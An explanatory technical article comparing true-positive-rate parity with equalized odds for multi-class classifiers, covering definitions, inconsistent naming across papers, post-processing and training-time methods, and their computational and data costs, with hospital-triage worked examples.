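# True-positive-rate parity as a substitute for equalized odds in multi-class classification

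## What do TPR parity and equalized odds require when there are many classes?

True-positive-rate parity (TPR parity) and equalized odds are two group fairness criteria for classifiers, which are programs that assign each person or case to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital's classifier, for example, may sort arriving patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases. A classifier may make more mistakes, or worse ones, for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another. A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of the classifier's output to be the same in every group, which an auditor can check. Equalized odds requires the rate of every particular kind of mistake to be the same across groups, whereas TPR parity requires this only of the rate at which the classifier correctly identifies the members of each class.

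Most of the early work on these criteria dealt with two classes, where the difference between them disappears. It opens up at three.

### The two-class case

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard definitions. In the loan example, Y is the true class (1 for an applicant who will repay, 0 for one who will default), Ŷ is the predicted class, and A is the protected attribute, such as gender or race, that divides people into groups. The true-positive rate for group a, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), is the share of applicants in the group who will repay that the classifier approves. The false-positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=a), is the share of those who will default that it approves.

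Equalized odds holds when Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For example, once we know whether a loan applicant will repay, the applicant's group gives no further information about the prediction. With two classes, this means that the groups must have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. They meant it for decisions in which class 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as college admission or a promotion, and it does not constrain predictions for people in class 0.

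Both criteria depend only on the joint statistics of true class, prediction and group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. An auditor who has those three columns of data can check both criteria without access to the model or its features. Neither criterion measures the quality of a classifier, since a perfect classifier satisfies both and so does one that approves every applicant.

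### Confusion matrices with three classes

With more than two classes, describing all of a group's errors takes a confusion matrix W^a rather than two rates. The entry W^a[y,k] = P(Ŷ=k | Y=y, A=a) is the share of group a's members in true class y whom the classifier puts in class k. Each row covers one true class and sums to 1. The diagonal entries W^a[y,y] are the true-positive rates, also called recall, with one for each class. Each off-diagonal entry is the rate of one particular error.

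Suppose that a hospital's triage classifier has the following matrices for two groups of patients, with the true-positive rates in bold.

| True class | Group 1: predicted routine | Group 1: predicted urgent | Group 1: predicted emergency | Group 2: predicted routine | Group 2: predicted urgent | Group 2: predicted emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | **0.90** | 0.08 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.08 | 0.02 |
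| Urgent | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Emergency | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.80** |

The two criteria are now easy to state for any number of classes K and any number of groups:

- TPR parity: for every class y, the diagonal entry W^a[y,y] is the same in all groups.
- Equalized odds: for every true class y and every predicted class k, the entry W^a[y,k] is the same in all groups.

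This classifier satisfies TPR parity because the three bold numbers are the same in both halves of the table. It fails equalized odds because the urgent and emergency rows differ between the groups. When it misclassifies an urgent patient, it rates the case too high three times out of four in group 1 but too low three times out of four in group 2. It also sends 15% of true emergencies in group 2 to the routine queue, compared with 5% in group 1.

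Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so in practice people allow a tolerance. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, let the relevant entries differ by at most α between any two groups. Setting α = 0 gives the exact criteria.

The entry-by-entry reading of equalized odds follows from the original definition. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that conditional independence makes sense for targets of any kind, including multi-class ones, and independence of Ŷ and A given Y is the same as equality of all the entries across groups. They defined equal opportunity only for a binary predictor with one favoured outcome, so anyone who wants a multi-class version has to choose one. Much of the confusion over names comes from that choice.

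### Why the criteria coincide at two classes and part at three

Each row of a confusion matrix sums to 1, so a row with K entries has K−1 free numbers. With two classes, each row has only one, so a class's true-positive rate determines the other entry in its row. The true-positive rate of class 0 is the share of defaulters whom the bank correctly turns down, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. If both classes' true-positive rates are equal across groups, the binary true-positive and false-positive rates are too, as equalized odds requires.

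With three classes, each row has two free numbers, and the diagonal entry fixes only one of them. In the urgent row above, a true-positive rate of 0.60 means that the two error rates sum to 0.40, but they can split it in any proportion. With K classes, TPR parity leaves K−2 numbers free in every row of every group.

TPR parity is weaker than equalized odds when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the two criteria are equivalent, and TPR parity is stronger than equal opportunity because it adds the condition for class 0.

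Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, faced the same choice when they looked for a multi-class form of equalized odds. At least three conditions on larger matrices agree with the binary definition. The first requires the rate of predicting class 1 to match across groups for each true class, which constrains only one column of the matrix. They rejected it because it gives one label a special status, whereas the two labels in the binary definition are interchangeable. The second requires equal diagonals, which is TPR parity. The third requires equal matrices, and they chose it because TPR parity treats all wrong predictions as having the same effect on the person. Whether that is a good reason depends on the application, which a later section discusses. Since all three conditions agree with the binary definition, that agreement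 cannot settle which one is right for many classes.

Sabato and colleagues also relate the two criteria precisely by replacing the predicted label with a record of whether the prediction was right or wrong. This reduces each group's matrix to two columns, and the reduced matrices are equal across groups exactly when TPR parity holds. TPR parity is therefore equalized odds applied to a coarser record of the classifier's predictions. Merging labels can hide differences between groups but cannot create them, and Sabato and colleagues show that merging them in this way never increases their measure of unfairness.

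### Equal errors force equal successes

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) splits equalized odds into "Diagonal Equality", which covers the diagonal of the confusion matrix, and "Off-diagonal Equality", which covers the other entries. It proves that Off-diagonal Equality is the stronger condition and is equivalent by itself to full equalized odds.

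The proof uses nothing but the row sums. For any group a and true class y,

W^a[y,y] = 1 − Σ W^a[y,k], summing over all k ≠ y.

If every off-diagonal entry is the same in all groups, then the sum on the right is too, and so is the true-positive rate on the left. Requiring the diagonal entries to be equal across groups therefore adds no further condition.

The converse fails when K > 2 because equal true-positive rates equalize only the sum of the errors in each row, not the individual errors. In the triage table, for example, the errors in the urgent row total 0.40 in both groups, but they are 0.10 and 0.30 in group 1 and 0.30 and 0.10 in group 2. When K = 2, each row has only one error term, so equal true-positive rates make the errors equal too.

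Grazioso and colleagues keep Off-diagonal Equality as a separate notion because the equivalence needs exact equality, which real classifiers rarely reach, and because a measure of off-diagonal differences alone is still informative. Since each row sums to one, if each off-diagonal entry may differ between groups by up to ε, the true-positive rate may differ by up to (K−1)ε, where K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.01, that is a harmless 0.02 for three classes, but 0.27 for 28. A classifier with 28 classes could therefore make each kind of error at nearly the same rate in every group and still recognise the members of some class far less often in one group than in another. An auditor with many classes should check the diagonal separately, even though it is redundant when the off-diagonal entries are exactly equal.

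### Equal accuracy and demographic parity

Equal accuracy, which is easy to mistake for TPR parity, requires the overall share of correct predictions to match across groups. A group's accuracy is the average of its true-positive rates, weighted by how common each class is in that group. The averaging can hide differences in the individual rates, and the weights can differ between groups. Grazioso and colleagues give an example of the first problem. Two men and two women apply for a loan, and one man and one woman would repay it. The classifier approves both men and refuses both women. Accuracy is 50% for each gender, but the true-positive rate for people who would repay is 1 for men and 0 for women, the largest possible gap.

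Groups can also have equal true-positive rates but different accuracy, because accuracy weights each class's rate by its share of the group. Suppose that 70% of group 1's patients in the triage example are routine, 20% urgent and 10% emergencies, while in group 2 the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The true-positive rates are identical, but accuracy is 83% in group 1 and 73% in group 2, because group 2 has more urgent cases, which the classifier is less accurate on. Accuracy would differ by just as much if the two matrices were identical, as equalized odds requires. Grazioso and colleagues call equalized odds strictly stronger than equal accuracy, which is right when the groups have the same mix of classes but not in general.

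Demographic parity requires the share of people the classifier assigns to each class, P(Ŷ=k | A=a), to be the same across groups, regardless of their true classes. With the case mix just given, a perfect triage classifier would send 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 to the emergency room, so it would violate demographic parity but satisfy both TPR parity and equalized odds.

### One condition under several names

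The literature has no settled vocabulary for any of this. The fullest early set of multi-class definitions is that of Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, who extended a method of Hardt and colleagues for adjusting a finished classifier's outputs. Their matrices have the true classes in columns, so a reader must transpose them to compare them with the table above; the diagonal stays where it is. They define four criteria:

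- "Term-by-term multiclass equality of odds": the whole matrices are equal. This is equalized odds.
- "Classwise multiclass equality of odds": the diagonals are equal, and so is each class's false detection rate.
- "Multiclass equality of opportunity": the diagonals are equal. This is TPR parity.
- "Multiclass demographic parity": the shares of people predicted to be in each class are equal.

Putzel and Lee have published two formulas for the false detection rate in the classwise criterion. In the paper, the rate is the share of the classifier's mistakes in a group that were predictions of class k. In *Blackbox Multiclass Fairness* (2022), the slides of a talk on the same work, it is the share of the group's members outside class k whom the classifier assigns to k. The first formula conditions on the prediction being wrong, while the second conditions on the true class. The second is called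 the one-vs-rest false-positive rate because it compares one class with all the others combined.

The slides very probably have the intended formula. With two classes, it reduces to the ordinary false-positive rate, so the classwise criterion becomes equalized odds, as the name suggests. The paper's formula does not reduce this way. Suppose two groups both have false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%, but half of one group and a fifth of the other belong to class 1. False positives then make up half of the mistakes in the first group and 80% in the second, so the paper's formula would give a violation even though equalized odds holds exactly. The slides' formula also suits the paper's method, which needs conditions that are linear in the quantities it adjusts. The slides' denominator, the number of people outside class k, is fixed by the data, while the paper's denominator, the number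 of mistakes, changes with every adjustment.

On either formula, the classwise criterion includes TPR parity, so it is at least as strict. When all groups have the same mix of classes, its strictness lies between that of TPR parity and that of equalized odds. When the mixes differ, equalized odds no longer implies it. For example, if both groups of patients have group 1's matrix and keep their earlier case mixes, equalized odds holds exactly, but the classifier sends 8% of group 1's non-emergency patients to the emergency room and 19.5% of group 2's. The rates differ because group 2 has a larger share of urgent patients, who are the non-emergency patients the classifier most often mistakes for emergencies.

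The table lists the names that these works attach to each condition.

| What must be equal across groups | Name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| All entries of the matrix | Equalized odds | "Term-by-term multiclass equality of odds" (Putzel and Lee); "multiclass equalized odds" (Sabato and colleagues) |
| The diagonal | TPR parity | "Multiclass equality of opportunity" (Putzel and Lee); "Multiclass Equal Opportunity" (Xian and Zhao); "Diagonal Equality" (Grazioso and colleagues) |
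| The diagonal and the one-vs-rest false-positive rates | Classwise equality of odds | "Classwise multiclass equality of odds" (Putzel and Lee) |
| The true-positive rate of class 1, out of two classes | Equal opportunity | "Equal Opportunity (TPR Parity)" (Xian and Zhao) |

"Multi-class equal opportunity" is the most common name for TPR parity, but it is slightly misleading because the definition reduces to equalized odds when K = 2, not to the equal opportunity of Hardt and colleagues. Xian and Zhao use "TPR parity" for the binary condition, which covers only one class. Putzel and Lee's table of experimental results has one entry labeled simply "Equalized Odds" and another for the term-by-term criterion, so by elimination the first must mean the classwise criterion.

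Grazioso and colleagues report that Purificato and colleagues (2024), who worked on models of user behaviour, also give the diagonal equation as the multi-class form of equalized odds. That would be correct with two classes, but with more, a classifier like the one in the triage example would count as satisfying equalized odds while making different errors for different groups. Grazioso and colleagues also mention Rouzot and colleagues' "Overall Misclassification Rate" criterion, which requires the chance of any error, given the true class, to match across groups. Since that chance is 1 minus the true-positive rate, the criterion is equivalent to TPR parity.

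Software can also mislead in the other direction. *Multi-Class Classification*, part of the documentation for Holistic AI's fairness library, describes a metric called "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity" as a distance between whole normalised confusion matrices, although the formula below it contains only true-positive rates. The library's metric for comparing only the diagonals is "Multiclass True Positive Difference". Someone who wants to check TPR parity and chooses "Multiclass Equality of Opportunity" by its name may therefore measure departures from equalized odds, and could reject a classifier that satisfies TPR parity exactly.

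## How is a classifier made to satisfy TPR parity?

A developer whose classifier has unequal true-positive rates can either change the outputs of the finished model or train a new model under a fairness constraint. Changing the outputs, called post-processing, requires no access to the training process, so it also works on a model that the developer rents from another company. The simplest post-processing method uses only the predicted labels. If the model also supplies class probabilities, the correction can be much more selective.

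### Replacing predicted labels

Putzel and Lee's method needs each person's predicted label, true label and group. From these it computes a replacement table P^a for each group a. The entry P^a[k,j] is the probability that a member of group a with predicted label k receives new label j. The new label may depend only on the predicted label and the group, so members of a group with the same predicted label have the same probabilities.

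This restriction makes the effect of a table easy to calculate. If W^a is the group's original confusion matrix, the matrix after the replacements is the product W^a P^a, and its diagonal holds the new true-positive rates:

new TPR of class y in group a = Σ W^a[y,k] · P^a[k,y], summing over all k.

Each term is the share of class y that the model labelled k, times the probability that label k is replaced by y. The developer estimates W^a from the data, so only the replacement probabilities are unknown, and the new rates are linear in them. With G groups, TPR parity becomes K(G−1) linear equations. The expected number of errors is also linear in these probabilities, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the tables that equalize the rates with the fewest expected errors.

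Suppose that group 1 has the triage matrix from the earlier example, with true-positive rates of 0.90 for routine, 0.60 for urgent and 0.80 for emergency patients. This time group 2's rates are 0.90, 0.63 and 0.72. One way to reach parity is to change one in ten of group 1's emergency labels to urgent while keeping group 2's labels as they are. Group 1's emergency rate falls to 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model had labelled 30% of group 1's urgent patients as emergencies, and a tenth of those now get the right label, so the urgent rate rises to 0.63. All three rates now match across the groups, but the hospital misses more of group 1's emergencies. The linear program may find a pair of tables with a lower expected loss.

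The software has to pick that one in ten at random. In group 1's table, the row for the emergency label gives probability 0.9 to emergency and 0.1 to urgent. If the software always chose the more likely label, it would leave every emergency label unchanged and reproduce the original, unequal classifier. Putzel and Lee warn of this outcome. Their guarantee covers rates across a group, and it holds only if the software draws each new label with the probabilities in the table. Two patients with identical records can therefore receive different labels.

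The choice of what to minimise also matters, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies TPR parity too. Putzel and Lee tried two objectives on simulated data with three classes and 1,000 people per dataset. One was the plain error rate. The other weighted each combination of group and class equally, which amounts to maximising the sum of the true-positive rates. The adjusted classifier stopped predicting at least one class in 30% of the runs with the plain error rate and in 0.2% with the weighted objective. These figures pool four fairness criteria, so they don't give the risk for TPR parity alone, but they are a good reason to check that every class still occurs among the adjusted labels.

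The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish borderline cases from clear ones. In the example, a patient with an emergency probability of 0.99 is as likely to lose the emergency label as one with a probability of 0.40.

### From a linear program to a decision rule

Most classifiers compute the probability p_y(x) that a person with features x belongs to class y, and predict the class with the highest probability. LinearPost, Xian and Zhao's algorithm, adjusts the comparison between classes without changing the model.

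It also begins with a linear program, but the unknowns are now π(x,y), the probability of assigning a person with features x to class y. The program minimises the average risk, where the risk of predicting y is 1 − p_y(x), the chance that the prediction is wrong. Each person's assignment probabilities must sum to 1. For TPR parity, each group's true-positive rate for class y must also lie within α/2 of a central value, which is another unknown. This is equivalent to requiring that no two groups' rates differ by more than α, but it takes one comparison per group instead of one per pair of groups.

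The program estimates the true-positive rates without using true labels. A person in group a with a 0.3 probability of being an emergency patient counts as 0.3 of one. The program adds up these fractions across the group, and the estimated rate for emergencies is the share of that total that the classifier sends to the emergency room. Once the model has been trained, a developer can therefore run this step on unlabelled records.

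The solution of this linear program assigns classes only to the people in the data. A rule for new people comes from its dual, a companion program with a variable ψ[a,y] for the constraint on each group and class. Each variable measures how much a slight change in its constraint would change accuracy. For any one class, the variables sum to zero across the groups. By complementary slackness, a standard property of linear programs, an optimal classifier assigns a person only to a class with the lowest sum of the risk and a "fairness risk", an offset computed from the dual variables. The rule therefore classifies a new person by computing this sum for each class and choosing the class where it is smallest.

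### One multiplier per group and class

Xian and Zhao give the offset in a general form that covers several criteria. For TPR parity with a known group, it reduces to something very simple. The constraint on class y in group a concerns only people who truly belong to y, and a member of group a does so with probability p_y(x), computed from the features and the group together. The offset for predicting y is therefore −p_y(x) · ψ[a,y] / P(A=a, Y=y). Adding it to the risk gives

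1 − p_y(x) − p_y(x) · ψ[a,y] / P(A=a, Y=y) = 1 − β[a,y] · p_y(x),

where β[a,y] = 1 + ψ[a,y] / P(A=a, Y=y). The smallest value of this expression belongs to the class with the largest product, so the rule is:

predict the class y with the largest β[a,y] · p_y(x).

If a patient has probabilities of 0.40 for routine, 0.45 for urgent and 0.15 for emergency, the unadjusted prediction is urgent. If the patient's group has a multiplier of 1.2 for routine and 1 for the other two classes, the products are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.15, and the prediction becomes routine. A patient with probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 stays urgent, because 0.36 is still less than 0.55. The multiplier changes a prediction only when the probability of routine is close to the highest probability, and these changes reduce expected accuracy the least. Switching the first patient to routine lowers the chance of a correct prediction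 by 0.05. In effect, the rule counts each correctly recognised routine patient in this group as 1.2 correct predictions.

Since the dual variables for a class sum to zero, its multipliers average 1 across groups when each group is weighted by its share of the class. If one group's multiplier is above 1, another's must therefore be below 1. For example, with two groups, if a third of all routine patients belong to group 1 and its multiplier is 1.2, group 2's must be 0.9.

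Equalized odds also constrains every kind of error, so it needs more than multipliers. The score of class y becomes

Σ B^a[j,y] · p_j(x), summing over all true classes j,

where B^a is a K×K table of weights for group a. The diagonal of the table does the work of the multipliers, while each off-diagonal weight encourages or discourages one particular error. Suppose that the classifier sends too many of this group's emergencies to the routine queue, and that the weight for this error is −0.4. The first patient's routine score falls from 0.48 to 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42, and the prediction goes back to urgent. The TPR-parity rule has no such brake, because the probability of an emergency does not enter the routine score at all. With 28 classes, it uses 28 numbers per group, compared with 784 for equalized odds.

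### When the group is unknown

If a person's group is not recorded, or the developer is barred from using it at prediction time, LinearPost needs a model that estimates the probability of each combination of group and class from the features. When these probabilities are put into the general formula, the rule keeps the same form, but the multiplier for class y becomes a weighted average of the groups' multipliers. Each group's weight is the probability that the person belongs to it, given the features and assuming the true class is y.

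Suppose again that the routine multipliers are 1.2 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2. (In practice they would change somewhat, since the linear program computes new ones for this setting.) If the patient with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 is equally likely to come from either group, the multiplier is 1.05, the routine score is 0.42, and the prediction stays urgent. It changes to routine only if the probability that the patient belongs to group 1 is above 75%. The correction depends on how much a person resembles each group rather than on which group they belong to, so a member of group 1 whose features are typical of group 2 will be treated much like a member of group 2. Parity can still hold for the groups as a whole.

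### Why calibration matters

Whether or not the group is known, LinearPost uses estimated probabilities in place of true classes, so errors in the probabilities can cause errors in the true-positive rates. Suppose group 2 has 100 patients. Half of them have an estimated emergency probability of 0.8, and the classifier sends them to the emergency room. The other half have an estimated probability of 0.2 and go elsewhere. By these estimates there are 40 + 10 = 50 emergencies, and the classifier recognises 40 of them, a rate of 80%. If the real frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, there are still 50 emergencies, but the classifier recognises only 30, a rate of 60%. If group 1's true rate is 80%, the linear program will treat the groups' rates as equal when they differ by 20 percentage points.

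A calibrated model avoids this. Of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.8, 80% belong to the class. Xian and Zhao prove that LinearPost needs a somewhat stronger version of calibration, called multicalibration. Among people whose relevant predictions are all the same, the estimates of group and class membership must be right on average. This is enough because the rule treats those people alike, so errors that cancel among them don't affect the rates. The gaps then stay within α even when the predictions are crude, but they can reach α + ε if the condition fails by ε.

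Crude predictions still reduce accuracy, and the bound on that loss gets worse as the tolerance α shrinks. Limited data also introduces sampling error. Xian and Zhao's bound on this error depends most on the rarest "group", which for TPR parity means a combination of group and class, such as emergency patients in group 2. A large dataset can therefore still contain too few examples of a rare class in a minority group.

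In their experiments, calibrating the model on extra labelled data often improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not for every dataset, model and criterion. They used Platt scaling and isotonic regression, standard tools that don't guarantee multicalibration. A developer who calibrates a model this way still has to measure the rates on new labelled data.

### What is left to chance

The multiplier rule decides every case except ties. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, by Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), proves more generally that, under constraints that are linear in the assignment probabilities, an optimal classifier needs to randomise only among classes tied for the lowest adjusted cost. This requires far less randomness than the label-replacement method, which applies the same replacement probabilities to everyone with a given label.

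Ties are rare if the probabilities vary smoothly from person to person, but they can be common if a model uses only a few features, because many people then have identical probabilities. Parity may require assigning people with the same probabilities to different classes. LinearPost handles this by adding a little random noise to each risk before comparing the classes. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, the noise was at most one ten-thousandth of the average size of the largest risk.

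Sometimes the noise has a much bigger effect. Suppose there are two classes and the model separates them better in group 1 than in group 2 at every threshold. Equalizing the rates then means giving group 1 worse predictions than the model could. The linear program does this by pushing both of group 1's multipliers towards zero, which shrinks the products until even tiny noise can decide the outcome, and some of group 1's predictions become random. The same argument applies with more than two classes. Models are commonly better for one group, so a developer should check how often repeated runs give the same person different labels.

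For developers who want identical people to get identical predictions, Xian and Zhao suggest switching off the noise and tuning a tolerance α above zero. Parity is then only approximate.

### Training under a fairness constraint

Training-time methods change what the model learns, rather than only adjusting an existing model's predictions as post-processing does, but they make training longer and less predictable. The best-known is the reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 for two classes. It turns fair training into a series of ordinary training jobs. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to any number of classes.

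Their algorithm, GEG for short, is a game between two procedures, a "learner" that trains classifiers and an "auditor" that sets a penalty for violating each fairness constraint. The penalties start out equal, and each round then goes as follows:

1. For every training example, the algorithm gives each class a score. The true class starts at +1 and the others at −1. It then adds a term for each constraint, which depends on the current penalty and on how assigning the person to that class would affect the constraint.
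2. The class with the highest score becomes the example's temporary label, provided that the score is positive. Otherwise the example keeps its true label. The largest score in absolute value sets how much the example counts.
3. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the relabelled and reweighted data.
4. The auditor measures how far the new classifier violates each constraint and shifts the penalties towards the constraints with the largest violations.

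The rounds end when neither side could gain much by changing its choice. The result is a collection of classifiers, and the software draws one at random for each prediction, so this method also relies on chance.

GEG can enforce demographic parity, equalized odds or both. Boubekraoui and colleagues use TPR parity only to measure results. A developer could easily add it as a constraint by keeping only those of their equalized-odds constraints in which the predicted class equals the true class.

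The original algorithm assumed two classes and usually enforced one criterion at a time. GEG handles multiple classes without treating any as the favoured outcome, and it can combine criteria. LinearPost could already do both after training, but GEG does them during training, which is new.

Boubekraoui and colleagues report that GEG reduced TPR gaps on all seven of their multi-class datasets and left smaller gaps than Putzel and Lee's method. However, their printed formula for the gap subtracts one group's true-positive rate from the other's for each class, takes the largest of these signed differences, and only then takes the absolute value. Differences of −0.30, 0.01 and 0 would therefore give a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.30. If their code follows the formula, the reported gaps may be too small.

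#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's internal features. The classifier learns to predict the class while making the group hard for the adversary to predict. In Xian and Zhao's experiments with multi-class equal opportunity and equalized odds, the adversary also received information about the class label.

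If adversarial training worked perfectly, the features of people in the same true class would contain no information about their group. Any prediction based on those features would then satisfy equalized odds, which is a much stronger condition than TPR parity. An adversary for TPR parity alone should be given only the true class and whether the prediction was right, the coarser record that Sabato and colleagues used to relate the two criteria. In practice, the adversary never fails completely. Xian and Zhao found the training unstable, because the two networks pull the features in opposite directions, and in most cases it could not make the gaps as small as post-processing did.

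#### OptFair

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OptFair, a method that derives a training procedure and a post-processing procedure from one formula. The paper describes the optimal classifier with a K×K matrix of weights for each group, much like the table B^a. It works out only demographic parity in full, but its definitions cover the other criteria. Under TPR parity, the off-diagonal adjustments are zero and the diagonal holds one multiplier per class, which again averages 1 across the groups, so the multiplier rule follows from two separate derivations.

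OptFair's tolerance ξ, unlike Xian and Zhao's α, limits how far each group's rate may be from the rate in the whole population, so two groups can differ by as much as 2ξ. Comparing the methods at the same nominal tolerance therefore allows OptFair larger differences between groups.

OptFair trains a network with a version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in which the matrix sets the target for each example. For TPR parity, if all the multipliers are positive, this is very close to ordinary cross-entropy with each person's loss multiplied by β[a,y]. For example, a routine patient in a group with a multiplier of 1.2 counts as 1.2 patients. For equalized odds, the loss also has to steer each group's errors towards particular wrong classes. OptFair alternates between a few updates of the network and an update of the multipliers based on the remaining gaps, so it can keep improving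 one network, whereas GEG trains a new classifier in every round.

For post-processing, OptFair adds a term that rewards spreading probability over several classes. This makes the problem smooth, so a simple gradient method can solve it, and removes the need for LinearPost's assumption that there is a unique best class. Chzhen and colleagues use the same technique in a framework that can also limit how often a classifier abstains or how many of an earlier model's decisions it changes.

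The drawback is that predictions become more random. The probability of predicting class y becomes proportional to exp(s_y/τ), where s_y is the adjusted score and τ controls how much the probability spreads across classes. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.02 or 0.05 and call the resulting classifier nearly deterministic, which is true for clear cases but not for close ones. For the patient with adjusted scores of 0.48 for routine, 0.45 for urgent and 0.15 for emergency, the software would predict routine about 82% of the time and urgent about 18% at τ = 0.02, and roughly 65% and 35% at τ = 0.05.

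Zhang and colleagues also tested versions that always choose the highest-scoring class or train a single final classifier. Across four datasets, accuracy differed from that of the randomised versions by less than one percentage point, while the fairness gap grew in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a small amount. The tests used demographic parity, so the effect on true-positive rates could differ. The classifiers also missed the requested tolerance, with measured gaps of 0.004 to 0.059 against a requested maximum of 0.001.

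In their comparisons, OptFair generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than LinearPost and other earlier methods. However, they ran all the post-processing methods without calibration, which LinearPost's fairness guarantee depends on, so the results don't show which is better under Xian and Zhao's full procedure. Combining OptFair's two procedures, by training a model under equalized odds and then adjusting its outputs, didn't help much. On two datasets, the results mostly fell between those of the two procedures used alone.

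## How much cheaper is TPR parity than equalized odds?

Enforcing either criterion takes computing time and data, and usually lowers accuracy. TPR parity needs far less computing time when there are many classes. It is harder to estimate how much less data it needs and how much less accuracy it loses, because few published experiments compare the two criteria under the same conditions.

### Constraints and computing time

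Making one entry of the confusion matrix equal across G groups takes G−1 equations. TPR parity covers the K diagonal entries, so it needs (G−1)K equations. Equalized odds covers all K² entries, but one entry in each row follows from the others, which leaves (G−1)K(K−1) equations. Equalized odds therefore needs K−1 times as many equations as TPR parity, however many groups there are.

| Classes | Groups | Equations for TPR parity | Equations for equalized odds |
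|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 28 | 2 | 28 | 756 |
| 28 | 10 | 252 | 6,804 |

Software that allows a tolerance needs more constraints than this. LinearPost uses two inequalities for each group and entry, one for the upper limit on the rate and one for the lower. With 28 classes and two groups, that makes 112 inequalities for TPR parity and 3,136 for equalized odds. For equalized odds, LinearPost constrains all 28 entries in each row because, with a tolerance, no entry follows exactly from the others.

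Xian and Zhao timed this step on several datasets, using a tolerance of 0.001. One was US census data with five income brackets and five racial groups. Another was Bias in Bios, a benchmark of online biographies labelled with 28 occupations and two genders.

| Dataset | People used | Seconds for TPR parity | Seconds for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 5 classes, 5 groups | 116,515 | 17–20 | 77–88 |
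| Bias in Bios, 28 classes, 2 groups | 55,080 | 41 | 2,826 |

Equalized odds took four to five times as long as TPR parity on the census data, roughly in line with having five times as many inequalities. On Bias in Bios it took 68 times as long with 28 times as many inequalities. Each inequality requires a lot of computation because it involves everyone in the data. The experiments treated the group as unknown, so each person had some probability of belonging to every combination of group and class. The fairness constraints on Bias in Bios therefore contain about 6 million coefficients under TPR parity and 173 million under equalized odds. Demographic parity, which needs the same number of inequalities as TPR parity, took 39 seconds.

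With two classes, TPR parity saves no computation because it is equivalent to equalized odds. Xian and Zhao's two-class timings compare equalized odds with equal opportunity for class 1 alone, and even that difference is small, at about 4 seconds versus 6 on the largest dataset.

A developer who needs only one solution can easily wait 47 minutes for it, but the difference matters more when they have to choose a tolerance. Trying 20 tolerances on five random splits of Bias in Bios would take a little over an hour for TPR parity and more than three days for equalized odds.

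Memory can be a harder limit than time. In *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022), Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues presented FairProjection, a post-processing method that multiplies a model's class probabilities by correction factors. They designed it for large datasets and ran it on more than a million records. But when Xian and Zhao used it to enforce equalized odds on their multi-class problems, it ran out of memory.

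Part of the reason may be that FairProjection uses a separate constraint matrix for each person, with one row per inequality and one column per class. Under equalized odds, each matrix for Bias in Bios would have 3,136 rows and 28 columns. If the software stores every entry in single precision, the matrices for 55,080 people take up about 19 gigabytes. TPR parity, which is not on FairProjection's published list of criteria, would need 0.7 gigabytes. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on the census data, where equalized odds would need only 0.6 gigabytes by the same calculation.

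For methods that work during training, how much computation TPR parity saves depends on the algorithm. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for GEG in which the number of training rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities, so going from 112 to 3,136 inequalities multiplies the rounds by only 1.7. In Zhang and colleagues' worst-case guarantee for OptFair, the rounds grow in proportion to the number of constraints, so the same increase multiplies them by 28. Real training runs may stop much earlier.

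### How much data equalized odds needs

A correction that works on the data used to compute it may fail on new people. Putzel and Lee tested this for full equalized odds on four datasets. They trained a random forest on each one and computed the replacement tables from 80% of the people. They then applied the tables to the remaining 20%, repeating this until everyone had been held out once. The table compares the results with those from computing and testing the replacement tables on the full dataset. Disparity is the average entry-by-entry difference between the groups' confusion matrices.

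| Dataset | People | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, same data | Accuracy after, held-out data | Disparity before | Disparity after, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 3 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 3 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 5 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

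On the data used for fitting, the disparity was zero in all four cases because the linear program enforces exact equality. On held-out data, the disparity fell for the bar exam but rose for the other three, including obesity, where the classifier also lost almost half its accuracy.

Putzel and Lee blame small samples, and the largest dataset did best. But the bar-exam result is a weak success. The average true-positive rate there was only 36% before the correction and 33% afterwards. With three classes, a classifier that gives everyone the same label also averages 33%, and it has no disparity.

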